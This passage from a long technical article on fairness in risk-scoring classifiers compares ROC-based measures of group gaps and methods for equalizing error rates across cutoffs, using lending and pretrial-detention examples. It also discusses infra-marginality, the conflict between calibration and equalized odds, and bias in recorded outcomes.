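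A drawback of standardizing is that the result depends on who is in the sample. If 90% of each group in the half-point shift example were negatives instead of 50%, the standardized TPR gap would fall from 10.9 to 8.6 points, even though no TPR would change. Most of the weight would also be on low scores, which matter little to a lender that approves only the top tenth of applicants.

An average of absolute gaps also doesn't show which group is worse off, so Becker and colleagues report how much of the gap favors each group. In a model trained on German credit data, removing sex from the inputs cut the standardized TPR gap from 8.3 to 4.8 points. It also reversed the gap's direction, from 99% to women's disadvantage to 93% to their advantage. With about 300 people in the test data, however, the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.32).

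### When zero guarantees equal treatment

Cross-group AUCs can be equal even if the score works worse for one group. Suppose group a's negatives and positives have mean scores of 0 and 1.5, and group b's have means of 0.25 and 1.25, all with a standard deviation of 1. The positives of each group are then on average 1.25 points above the negatives of the other, so both cross-group AUCs are 0.81 and the two cross-ROC curves coincide. But at a cutoff of 1, the lender approves fewer of group b's repayers than group a's (60% against 69%) and more of its defaulters (23% against 16%). The problem shows up in the AUC gap, since the within-group AUCs are 0.86 for group a and 0.76 for group b.

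Some differences between groups don't show up in any measure based on areas. Borkan and colleagues simulated a subgroup whose scores had the same averages as the background's but were more spread out. Toxic and harmless comments were still fully separated, so all three of their AUCs were 1.0, and the average equality gaps were within 0.02 of zero. In a simpler lending example, the negatives' scores have the same distribution in both groups and are all below 50. The positives, who are the repayers, have scores spread evenly from 70 to 90 in group a and from 60 to 100 in group b. At a cutoff of 90, the lender approves none of group a's repayers and a quarter of group b's. At 70, it approves all of group a's and three quarters of group b's.

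The table gives each measure for the half-point shift and for this narrow-and-wide example. The last four rows compare positives only.

| Measure | Half-point shift | Narrow and wide | Does zero guarantee equal rates at every cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC gap | 0 | 0 | No, it ignores shifts and differences can cancel |
| ABROCA | 0 | 0 | No, it ignores shifts |
| Cross-group AUC gap | 0.16 | 0 | No, differences can cancel |
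| Area between the cross-ROC curves | 0.16 | 0 | No, it can miss poorer separation |
| Average equality gap | 0.14 | 0 | No, differences can cancel |
| Largest gap (Kolmogorov) | 19.7 points | 25 points | Yes |
| Average gap (Wasserstein) | 5 points | 5 points | Yes |
| Standardized average gap | 10.9 points | 6.3 points | Yes |

For the last three rows, "yes" means equal true positive rates. A guarantee of equalized odds requires zero for the negatives as well.

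Becker and colleagues prove that if the standardized gaps are zero for both outcomes, ABROCA and the area between the cross-ROC curves are zero too, and note that the reverse doesn't hold. In the narrow-and-wide example, no positive scores below any negative, so all the ROC curves are perfect however the positives are arranged. The reverse does hold if all four sets have continuous scores that cover the same range. If the groups' own curves then coincide, a single order-preserving adjustment turns group b's scores into group a's for both outcomes. If the cross-ROC curves coincide as well, the same adjustment must also turn group a's scores into group b's. An order-preserving adjustment that undoes itself when applied twice can't change any score, so the groups' scores already have the same distributions for each outcome.

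Like ABROCA, the last three measures are above zero by chance even for a fair score, so Becker and colleagues test each one by shuffling the data 1,000 times.

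## Adjusting a score so that many cutoffs are fair

A lender that finds a gap between groups can correct its decisions at its current cutoff, or it can change the score so that moving the cutoff later does not open a new gap. Correcting the decisions is simpler, and more elaborate methods may do no better as long as the cutoff stays the same.

### One operating point at a time

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on six sets of American survey data to predict outcomes such as income and employment. They tested four ordinary learning methods, alone and combined with five fairness methods, some of which alter the training data and others the training process. They tried each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 settings.

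Comparisons like this can mislead because a fairness method may start from a better score. Cruz and Hardt therefore applied a step they call unprocessing to every model, dropping any fairness requirement and giving each group the cutoff that made its decisions most accurate. They then took the most accurate of these models and set new group cutoffs for it, with lotteries where necessary, under a limit on the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps. At every limit, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as every other model with the same gap, within the margin of error.

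On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate score came from a fairness method, which suggests that the method helped by improving the predictions. Cruz and Hardt did not run tests on images or text, where ordinary models may be further from the best possible prediction and group cutoffs may work less well. They also did not test any of the methods below for making a score fair at many cutoffs.

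Group cutoffs and lotteries can target several criteria at once. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) start with the region of the ROC graph that each group can reach by mixing cutoffs. They search these regions for the most accurate set of points, one per group, that keeps the gap between groups on each chosen criterion within a tolerance. Selection rates, TPRs and FPRs are all linear in a point's coordinates, so this is an easy optimization problem. Precision is a ratio, so they fix a target precision, solve the problem and repeat for other targets. They then randomize some decisions to move each group to its point, changing as few of the original decisions as possible.

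With a tolerance of 5 percentage points for gaps between groups in selection rate, TPR, FPR and precision, accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS court records and from 79% to 69% on census income data with five groups. An idealized search that used the test data did at most one point better, so most of the loss came from imposing four criteria together. The final precision gap was 7 points on both datasets, slightly over the tolerance.

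The method also widened a gap it was not constrained to limit. On the income data, the share of people classed as negative who were actually positive differed between groups by 8 points before the adjustment and 23 points after. Jiang and Dobriban then tried to control this gap together with the gaps in TPR and precision, at a tolerance of 10 points. Accuracy fell to 57%, and the FPR gap grew from 9 to 57 points.

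These solutions still apply to one operating point at a time, so a company that sells one score to many lenders would have to supply a different set of cutoffs to each.

### Training that brings the distributions together

*Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* turns the condition for fairness at every cutoff, equal score distributions, into a training penalty:

training loss = prediction loss + η × distance between the groups' score distributions

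The developer chooses η. Zero gives an ordinary model, and larger values make the distributions more alike but reduce accuracy. For demographic parity, the distance is measured between everyone in group a and everyone in group b. For equalized odds, it is the sum of two distances, one between the groups' repayers and one between their defaulters.

The distance is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Training works best if this distance changes smoothly as the model changes, so the paper offers two approximations. One sorts scores into bins with blurred edges. The other treats the model's raw scores as normally distributed, and so needs only their means (μ) and standard deviations (σ):

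distance = ½ × [((μ_a − μ_b)² + σ_a²)/σ_b² + ((μ_a − μ_b)² + σ_b²)/σ_a²] − 1

For the half-point shift, this gives 0.25 each for repayers and defaulters. For two sets of scores with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, it gives 1.125. The penalty therefore responds to both shifts and unequal spread. But it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and spread, even if their shapes differ enough to produce gaps at some cutoffs.

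The paper tested both approximations with three types of model on the COMPAS records and compared the six results with an earlier training method that targets parity at the default cutoff. The equalized odds gap here is the average of the TPR and FPR gaps. The last column shows the difference between the largest and smallest gaps at cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Target and method | Accuracy | Gap at default cutoff, in points | Variation in the gap, in points |
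|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, no penalty | 68.4% | 18.8 | 12.3 |
| Equalized odds, earlier method | 63.2% | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| Equalized odds, six new models | 62.7–63.3% | 9.6–13.7 | 4.0–10.9 |
| Demographic parity, no penalty | 68.4% | 22.5 | 14.5 |
| Demographic parity, earlier method | 57.4% | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Demographic parity, six new models | 56.2–58.4% | 3.5–7.5 | 5.7–9.8 |

The earlier method for equalized odds narrowed the gap at the default cutoff but made it vary more across cutoffs than with no penalty. All six new models made it vary less. For demographic parity, only two of the six made the gap vary less than the earlier method did. Low variation doesn't guarantee fairness, since a score with a 15-point gap at every cutoff would have zero variation.

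The loss of accuracy is severe. An accuracy of 57% is barely better than predicting that nobody would reoffend, which would be right about 55% of the time because 45.1% of defendants in ProPublica's full dataset reoffended.

Part of the reason is that the model isn't given a defendant's race when it makes a prediction. Its only inputs are age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, so making the groups' scores similar probably means ignoring useful information. One of the methods that Jiang and Dobriban used for comparison does take each person's group as an input. On the same court records, it cut the selection gap from 28 to 6 points at one operating point, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. The two experiments used different models and data splits, but the contrast is large.

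### Constraints at chosen points

Vogel and colleagues argue that forcing the distributions to match everywhere would often ruin a score's ranking. They penalize gaps only at points that matter to the user. Training maximizes

AUC − λ × (sum of the absolute gaps at the chosen points)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A reference group's error rates define the points. For example, one point might be the cutoff at which 25% of the reference group's defaulters would get a loan, and the gap there is the difference between that 25% and the other group's FPR.

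The cutoff that produces a given rate changes as the model learns, so the program has to update it during training. Every 50 steps, the program measures both groups' rates on held-out data. If the rate at the cutoff is further from its target than the two groups' rates are from each other, the program moves the cutoff. Otherwise, it adjusts the penalty to bring the groups' rates closer together.

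In their experiments, Vogel and colleagues set points at 12.5% and 25% for both the FPR and the TPR. The table gives test results for three of their datasets. Each pair of figures shows the score without the constraints and then with them. The Adult data are census records of who earns more than $50,000, and the groups are women and men. The Bank data concern which customers will open a term deposit, and the groups are people aged 25 to 60 and everyone else.

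| | COMPAS | Adult | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.91 |
| FPR gap at 12.5%, in points | 26 → 1 | 31 → 6 | 9 → 3 |
| FPR gap at 25%, in points | 32 → 2 | 36 → 1 | 18 → 5 |
| TPR gap at 12.5%, in points | 29 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 6 |
| TPR gap at 25%, in points | 29 → 0 | 6 → 2 | 4 → 21 |

The gaps nearly vanished on COMPAS and shrank sharply on Adult. On Bank, the FPR gaps shrank, but one TPR gap grew from 4 to 21 points. Vogel and colleagues describe the distributions as equal at high scores on this dataset too, which doesn't match their figure. Penalties only discourage gaps, so a developer still has to check each gap on new data.

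The method is appealing because a few points can bound the gap over a whole interval, but by the inequality given earlier, two points at 12.5% and 25% guarantee little. Even if scores were spread evenly, the gap could be 12.5 percentage points larger between the two points than at them. If the highest density of scores were four times the lowest, it could be 31 percentage points larger, and keeping that excess below 5 percentage points from 0 to 25% would take 13 evenly spaced points. The near-equality across the interval on COMPAS and Adult is therefore an experimental result, much stronger than what the inequality guarantees.

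The interval may also leave out the cutoff in use. At a cutoff of 60, the first example lender approves 20% of defaulters and 70% of repayers. Its FPR is inside the tested range, but its TPR is far outside it, so the lender would need to add points around a TPR of 70%.

### Optimal-transport repair

Another approach leaves the trained model alone and changes the scores it produces. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, use it to move both groups' scores toward a common distribution:

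1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the score at that rank in each group.
3. Average the two scores, weighting each group by its size. This is the fully repaired score.
4. Mix it with the original: new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × fully repaired score.

Here λ is the strength of the repair, from 0 to 1. The next table shows the calculation for two groups of five applicants, with an asterisk for those who would repay.

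| Rank | Original, a | Original, b | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, a | Half repair, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90* | 70* | 80 | 85* | 75* |
| 2 | 80* | 60* | 70 | 75* | 65* |
| 3 | 70* | 40 | 55 | 62.5* | 47.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 15 |

With the original scores, a lender that approves everyone above 60 accepts three people from group a and one from group b. After a full repair, it accepts two from each. Because the groups now have identical sets of scores, they have equal selection rates at every cutoff.

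A full repair doesn't give equal opportunity, because more people in group a would repay. Before the repair, the lender approved all three of group a's repayers and one of group b's two. Afterwards, it approves two of the three in group a and both in group b, so group a is now at a disadvantage. With a half repair, the lender approves every repayer and no defaulter in either group, which satisfies equalized odds. But the half repair doesn't satisfy equalized odds at every cutoff. At a cutoff of 80, the lender approves one of group a's repayers and none of group b's.

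Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues choose the λ that minimizes the average gap over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. They say a score has distributional parity when this average is zero. In the example, on a scale of 0 to 100, the average TPR gap is 15 points with the original scores, 6.7 after a full repair and 5.8 after a half repair, the lowest value for any λ. Finding the best λ is easy because the average gap is a convex function of λ, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. It is convex because the repair never changes anyone's rank within their group, so the score at each rank among the repayers changes linearly with λ. The average gap is an average of absolute differences between these linear functions, which is always convex.

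The weights in step 3 affect how much each group's scores change. If group a were four times as large as group b, the top repaired score would be 86, so group a's top applicant would lose 4 points and group b's would gain 16. Weighting by group size minimizes the average squared change in scores. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues state the result for the average absolute change, but that would be smaller if the lender changed only the smaller group's scores.

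In a test on census income data, the repair with λ at about 0.73 reduced the average TPR gap between racial groups from 21.9 to 2.5 points and the worst gap at any cutoff from 43.0 to 6.8. The AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.816. For men and women, the average TPR gap fell from 6.5 to 1.4 points, but the paper's measure of equalized odds fell only from 3.5 to 3.2.

That measure may not capture equalized odds anyway. The paper defines it using the sum of the false negative and false positive rates. If the experiments compared this sum between groups, a TPR gap could cancel an FPR gap in the same direction. For example, with the half-point shift, both gaps are 15 points at a cutoff of 0.5, but the two groups' sums are equal. The paper's results on the TPR are easier to interpret.

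The repair preserves the ranking within each group, so it also leaves each group's ROC curve unchanged. It can remove a shift in scores between groups, but it can't fix a score that separates repayers from defaulters less well in one group.

A lender that wants only equal opportunity could instead match repayers by rank across the two groups. It would replace each score in group b with the score that the same share of repayers exceed in group a. If scores are continuous, this gives equal TPRs at every cutoff. This method amounts to working out group cutoffs for every possible TPR in advance and building them into the score. For the half-point shift, it would add half a point to every score in group b, which would also equalize the FPRs.

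### Keeping the order within each group

Preserving the order of people within each group is an advantage over methods that only compare distributions. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* gives an example with four loan applicants. Two women, Alice and Barbara, score 0.50 and 0.25, and two men, Carl and Dan, score 0.75 and 0.50. If a loan officer cuts Carl's score to 0.25, the women and the men have the same pair of scores, so demographic parity holds at every cutoff. But Carl, who had the stronger application, now ranks below Dan. Giving Carl 0.50 and Dan 0.25 would also satisfy demographic parity, and it would keep Carl ahead of Dan.

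A training penalty on distributions has the same value for both of these solutions. The prediction loss discourages pointless reversals, but some may remain if the penalty is strong.

### FROC

When one group's curve is lower, no change of scale can make the curves identical. The lender can improve its predictions for that group, or it can make its predictions for the other group worse. Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024), in *FROC*, automate the second option. Their method limits the distance between the groups' points at each cutoff t:

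|FPR_a(t) − FPR_b(t)| + |TPR_a(t) − TPR_b(t)| ≤ ε

The method starts from a list of cutoffs and plots both groups' points for each one. It keeps the lower curve unchanged and draws a diamond around each of that curve's plotted points, containing every point within distance ε. If the upper curve crosses the diamond, the method moves the other group's point to a crossing. Otherwise, it moves that point to the diamond's top or left corner, whichever loses less area under the curve.

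In the earlier example, the defaulters' scores have a mean of 0 in both groups, while the repayers' scores have a mean of 1.5 in group a and 1 in group b. At a cutoff of 0.5, both groups have an FPR of 31%, but the TPRs are 84% in group a and 69% in group b. If ε is 5 percentage points and the cutoffs on the list are close together, group a's point moves down to a TPR of 74%. To do this, the lender applies the usual cutoff to 81% of group a's applicants and, regardless of their scores, approves another 6% and refuses the other 13%.

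Even an applicant with a perfect score would have a 13% chance of refusal. The lender could avoid this unfairness to individuals by using the two-cutoff lottery described earlier, which can reach the same error rates and always approves the highest scorers.

When the groups' scores differ only by a shift, FROC gives the groups separate cutoffs and needs no lottery. In the half-point shift, the curves coincide, so group a's curve passes through the diamond around group b's point. If group b's cutoff is 1 and ε is again 5 points, raising group a's cutoff from 1 to about 1.41 moves its point to where the curve crosses the diamond's edge.

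Vummintala and colleagues prove that the method loses the least possible area if each point on the upper curve has an FPR close to its partner's and the upper curve crosses each diamond at most twice. A large shift breaks the first condition. They also assume that one curve stays above the other wherever a user would want to operate. If the curves cross, their published algorithm can leave a point unchanged even when it is more than ε from its partner, so a user would have to treat each stretch between crossings separately.

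In one experiment on the Adult data, the greatest distance between men's and women's ROC curves was 0.08, and limiting it to 0.05 reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. The women's curve was higher, so the method randomized decisions about women. Across all the experiments, accuracy fell by at most 2%.

### Requirements and costs

None of these methods uses a person's outcome at decision time, when nobody knows it yet. Most need outcomes from past cases, and some need the person's group membership each time the score is used.

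| Method | Criterion | Group needed at decision time? | Past outcomes needed for | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target points (Jiang and Dobriban) | Several at once, at one operating point | Yes | Finding the points | Accuracy 68% to 61% on COMPAS, 79% to 69% on income data |
| Threshold-invariant training | Demographic parity or equalized odds over all cutoffs, approximately | No | Training | Accuracy 68% to about 57% or 63% on COMPAS |
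| ROC constraints (Vogel and colleagues) | Equal TPRs and FPRs near chosen points | No | Training | AUC 0.72 to 0.70 on COMPAS, 0.91 to 0.87 on Adult |
| Optimal-transport repair | Demographic parity at all cutoffs, or the smallest average TPR or FPR gap | Yes | Choosing λ, except for demographic parity | AUC 0.834 to 0.816 on income data by race |
| FROC | Equalized odds within ε at listed cutoffs | Yes | Drawing the curves | Accuracy down by at most 2% |

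The losses in performance can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments imposed different fairness criteria and started from different gaps between groups. A fall in AUC also isn't comparable with a fall in accuracy. An optimal-transport repair can lower the overall AUC without changing the AUC within each group, because it changes how people in different groups rank against each other.

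Regulation B may bar American lenders from using any method that requires an applicant's race at decision time. *A Canonical Data Transformation* points out that a lender's model developers often can't see applicants' protected characteristics, while a separate compliance team can. It suggests that this team transform the data before the model scores anyone. The model would never receive the applicant's group, but the transformation would still depend on it, so the legal objection might remain.

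Each of these adjustments can also damage calibration, which none of the reported losses measure. Suppose the base rates in the half-point shift are 60% in group a and 41% in group b, so that a score of 1 means about a 69% chance of repayment in both. Moving group a's scores down by a quarter of a point and group b's up by the same amount gives equalized odds at every cutoff. But a score of 1 now means a 76% chance of repayment in group a and 60% in group b. A lender that breaks even at 69% and keeps its cutoff at 1 would refuse some profitable applicants in group a and approve some unprofitable ones in group b.

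## What a gap between groups proves, and which cutoffs should count

Before paying to close a gap in error rates between groups, a lender might ask whether the gap is unfair. Error rates can differ between groups even when the lender treats equally risky applicants the same, and they can appear equal when it doesn't.

### Equal risks, unequal error rates

In this invented example, a lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is above 60%.

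| Chance of repaying | Applicants, a | Applicants, b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 | Approve |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | Refuse |
| 10% | 20 | 50 | Refuse |

On average, 62 people in group a will repay. The lender approves 45 of them, for a TPR of 73%. In group b it approves 18 of the 38 who will repay, or 47%. The FPRs also differ, at 13% in group a and 3% in group b. Yet any two applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision. To raise group b's TPR to 73%, the lender would have to approve about 19 of the 30 people in group b with a 50% chance of repaying, while still refusing all 30 people in group a with the same chance.

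Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. If a lender held one group to a stricter standard, the difference would appear at the cutoff (the margin), where the lender separates people with almost the same chance of repaying. TPRs and FPRs also count people far from the cutoff, so they vary with the mix of applicants even when the standard stays the same.

The outcome test, an older check for discrimination, has the same weakness. It compares how often approved people in each group repay. If the lender lowers its cutoff to 40%, the repayment rate among approved applicants is 75% in group a and 66% in group b. An investigator might conclude that the lender demanded more of group a, although the cutoff was the same for both groups. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in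 North Carolina and found that outcome tests can mislead in practice as well as in theory. They propose a test that estimates each group's cutoff and risk distribution together.

### The case for one common cutoff

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, set out a case for holding all defendants to the same cutoff, although they say it is unclear which policy is best in any given situation. Suppose that detaining a defendant before trial costs society c, measured in violent crimes prevented, and that the defendant would commit a violent crime with probability p if released. Then

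benefit of detaining the defendant = p − c

The total benefit is highest when the court detains everyone with p above c and nobody else, whatever their group. The paper proves that the best way to equalize detention rates or FPRs is to give each group its own cutoff. If those cutoffs differ, the court will release some people who are riskier than others it detains.

To estimate how fairness constraints would affect violent crime, the researchers trained a risk model on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, with Y = 1 for a violent arrest within two years. They compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants. A single cutoff for everyone detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. When a rule equalized these false positive rates, 14% of the people it detained would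 have been released under the single cutoff, and violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7%. Equalizing detention rates instead raised it by an estimated 9%.

The researchers add a legal argument. Racial cutoffs would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of constitutional review in American courts.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that parity can harm both groups. In their example, the ideal cutoff for detention is a 25% risk, but equal FPRs would require cutoffs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper attaches these figures to the opposite groups, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a cutoff makes sense only this way round.) The court would detain white defendants who should go free and release high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would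 often come from their own communities. In the journal version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that formal fairness definitions typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning another policy would serve all the decision-maker's goals better.

### When the measured risk is unfair

All of this assumes that the court or lender knows people's risks equally well in every group. Suppose that each group has 100 people, half of whom will repay, but many people in group b have short credit histories. In group a, the score gives 40 people a 90% chance of repaying, 20 people a 50% chance and 40 people a 10% chance. In group b, it gives 10 people a 90% chance, 80 people a 50% chance and 10 people a 10% chance. The score is calibrated in both groups. With a cutoff of 60% for everyone, the lender approves 36 of the 50 repayers in group a but only 9 of the 50 in group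 b, because it can't tell which of the 80 people with a 50% chance will repay.

Group ROC curves help distinguish this case from the first example, where both AUCs were 0.85 and the TPR gap came from the mix of risks. Here the AUCs are 0.88 and 0.64. The lower AUC means that the score separates repayers from defaulters poorly in group b, but we can't tell from it whether better data would help.

A decision-maker could also withhold information on purpose. In an example by Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), 20% of both Black and white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The court uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant the average of 20%. The scores are calibrated and both groups face the same cutoff, yet the court never detains a white defendant. The researchers know of no organisation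 that has done this deliberately, but they compare it to redlining, in which lenders judged people by their neighbourhood to avoid lending to creditworthy minorities. An FPR gap would be a useful warning here, since the rate would be zero for white defendants and above zero for Black defendants.

Hardt and colleagues argue that parity requirements encourage decision-makers to collect better data. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that requiring equal FPRs can reward worse data. Their model was slightly better at separating reoffenders from non-reoffenders among Black defendants (AUC 0.76) than among white defendants (0.75), yet Black defendants had a much higher FPR. When they blurred the scores of Black defendants, the FPRs became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57. This is a strong objection to comparing FPRs alone, but a weaker one to equalized odds, which also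 compares TPRs. At the same FPR, such a poor score would identify a much smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

An FPR can also fall without anyone being better off. Suppose a court detains 20 of the 100 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime. Prosecutors then charge another 100 Black people with minor drug offences. None of these 100 would commit a violent crime, and the court releases them all. The FPR halves from 20% to 10%, although police and prosecutors are now treating Black people more harshly.

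Fairness is harder to judge when the estimates are accurate but past discrimination helped create the risks. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination contributed to the different reoffending rates in Broward County. They deny that this makes an accurate score unfair, or that altering the score would be a better policy than tackling the causes. They allow separate cutoffs in some cases, such as when detention does more harm in one community or when lending more to one group would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. We can't use error rates to decide whether a lender may pass on the effects of an injustice it did not commit.

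### Why calibration conflicts with equalized odds

If a score is calibrated within groups and the groups have different base rates, it can satisfy equalized odds at every cutoff only if it predicts perfectly. The proof needs only averages. Let m₁ be the average score among positives and m₀ the average among negatives. Equalized odds at every cutoff makes both averages the same in each group. In a group with base rate p, calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

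p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

which rearranges to

p × (1 − m₁ + m₀) = m₀

Two different values of p can both satisfy this equation only if the bracket is zero, in which case m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every negative must score 0 and every positive must score 1.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict with a calibrated score for two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. At a common cutoff of 0.5, their false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and their false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.3 changes its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's rates.

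### Reconciling them at one cutoff

The proof shows that error rates can't be equal across groups at every cutoff, but it doesn't rule out equal rates at one cutoff. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) use this distinction to design calibrated scores that give equal error rates at a common cutoff chosen in advance.

If a score is calibrated and the cutoff is 60%, at least 60% of approved applicants in each group must repay, and fewer than 60% of refused applicants would have repaid. Reich and Vijaykumar prove the converse, that any set of decisions meeting these two conditions in each group can come from a calibrated score. The simplest such score gives each approved applicant the repayment rate of approved applicants in their group, and each refused applicant the rate at which refused applicants in their group would have repaid. A developer therefore needs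 a point on the ROC graph that both groups can reach and that meets both conditions.

In this section's first example, such a point has an FPR of 22% and a TPR of 78%. To reach it, the developer classifies everyone with a 90% chance as positive, then holds a lottery among the people with a 50% chance, adding about 7 of the 30 in group a and 23 of the 30 in group b.

| Group | Approved | New score if approved | New score if refused | TPR | FPR |
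|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 57 | 85% | 32% | 78% | 22% |
| b | 43 | 68% | 15% | 78% | 22% |

The new score is calibrated, and both groups have the same error rates. But it does this by hiding information from the lender, which would not knowingly approve someone with a 50% chance. It also treats people with the same risk differently, since someone with a 50% chance gets a loan 22% of the time in group a and 78% in group b. Reich and Vijaykumar's full method looks for the most accurate score that meets the conditions, so it would preserve more detail than these two scores per group, but it still randomizes some scores.

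Closing a gap between groups can reduce accuracy only slightly. The researchers removed the racial error gap from COMPAS at a cutoff of 0.54 while keeping its scores calibrated. In a simulated lending test with survey data, they equalized only the TPRs of people with more and less education. This moved the TPRs from 79.5% and 66.1% to 72.7% for both groups and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. Leaving sensitive information out of the model instead raised losses by 14% and reduced the TPRs to 60.3% and 51.8%.

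In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) try another way around the conflict by leaving some cases undecided. One version defers people until the remaining members of each group have the same distribution of scores. Any common cutoff then gives the groups equal TPRs, FPRs and precision among the people who remain. In the first example, this would mean deferring 30 of group a's applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 30 of group b's with a 10% chance. Somebody still has to decide those cases, and approving group a's 30 while refusing group b's 30 would bring the gap back. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates among the decided cases don't guarantee that the whole process is fair.

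### Biased outcomes

Every curve and proof so far relies on the recorded value of Y. If the records are biased, the curves are too.

Suppose police rearrested 40 of the 100 defendants in each of two groups. In each group, a score flagged 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, so both groups have a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 20%. In group b, the people rearrested were exactly those who reoffended. In group a, another 20 people reoffended without being caught, and the score flagged 4 of them, the same 20% as among everyone who wasn't rearrested. The score therefore flagged 34 of group a's 60 reoffenders, so its real TPR there is only 57%.

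Checking other cutoffs would not reveal the problem. If the recorded curves are identical, and uncaught reoffenders score like other people without an arrest, then

hidden TPR gap at t = (share of group a's reoffenders who were not caught) × (TPR(t) − FPR(t))

The rates on the right are the recorded rates. In this example, one third of the reoffenders were not caught, so the hidden gap is a third of the recorded curve's height above the diagonal. Biased records can also create an apparent gap where none exists.

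Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) recommend predicting serious crime instead of minor offences, because police discretion affects arrests for serious crime less. They cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violence matches victims' reports and people's own accounts of their offending. But Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, cite a study that found the chance of an arrest for a violent offence still varies with features of the offence, including race. Predicting violence therefore probably reduces the bias in arrest data but doesn't remove it.

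Courts also try to predict whether defendants will flee, but usually record only whether they missed a hearing. Bao and colleagues point out that people often miss hearings because of work, transport or scheduling problems, which are related to race and class. Outcomes are also missing for people who were detained, because a court can't observe whether they would have reoffended if released. An auditor can compare arrests with self-reported offending, or recalculate the curves under different assumptions about the bias, but can't tell from the recorded scores, groups and outcomes which assumption is right.

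### The same data from two different causes

Even perfect records of the score, group and outcome may not be enough to determine whether a classifier is fair. Hardt and colleagues show this with two scenarios that produce the same data. They code both the group and the outcome, Y, as 1 or −1. For a loan applicant, Y = 1 could mean repaying the loan.

In Scenario I, a person's financial activity is related to group only through Y. The most accurate score adds A to a measure of this activity. This score seems to profile people, since everyone in group 1 gains a point and everyone in group −1 loses one. A feature closely tied to group, such as the language a person speaks at home, could have the same effect.

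In Scenario II, the most accurate score is a measure of wealth. Wealth determines the chance of repayment, and group membership makes no difference once wealth is known. The score does not seem directly discriminatory, although wealth differs between the groups.

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that, in both scenarios,

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a))

R follows a normal distribution with mean a + y and standard deviation 1, among people with A = a and Y = y

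The base rates are 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. At a cutoff of 0, the TPRs are 98% and 50%, and the FPRs are 50% and 2%. The groups' ROC curves match, and a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups, but there is a gap between the groups at every cutoff. Because R, A and Y have the same joint distribution in the two scenarios, any test that uses only these three variables must give the same result for both.

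Subtracting A from the score gives equalized odds at every cutoff. In Scenario I, this removes the bonus for group 1 and leaves financial activity. In Scenario II, it lowers the scores of people in group 1 and raises those of people in group −1, regardless of their wealth. Hardt and colleagues compare this to affirmative action and defend it because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the lender. Someone who believes in treating equal risks equally would keep the original score in both scenarios, since people with the same score have the same chance of repaying.

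Even with the input data, an auditor would need to know what the inputs mean and how they cause repayment, because the same numbers can fit more than one explanation. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate. They don't take a violation as proof of unfairness or a pass as proof of fairness.

Many people also seem to care about what causes a gap. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) asked 85 people to judge models in an imaginary medical setting. They preferred equal outcomes when a model performed equally well for each group or when they had no information about its performance. When performance differed, especially in ways that matched an imbalance in the training data, they judged models that preserved the difference to be fairer. The study was small and covered only one hypothetical decision. Participants were also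 most accepting of a difference when it matched an imbalance in the training data, which a critic might tell the developer to address by collecting more data.

### Every cutoff, a plausible range or the one in use

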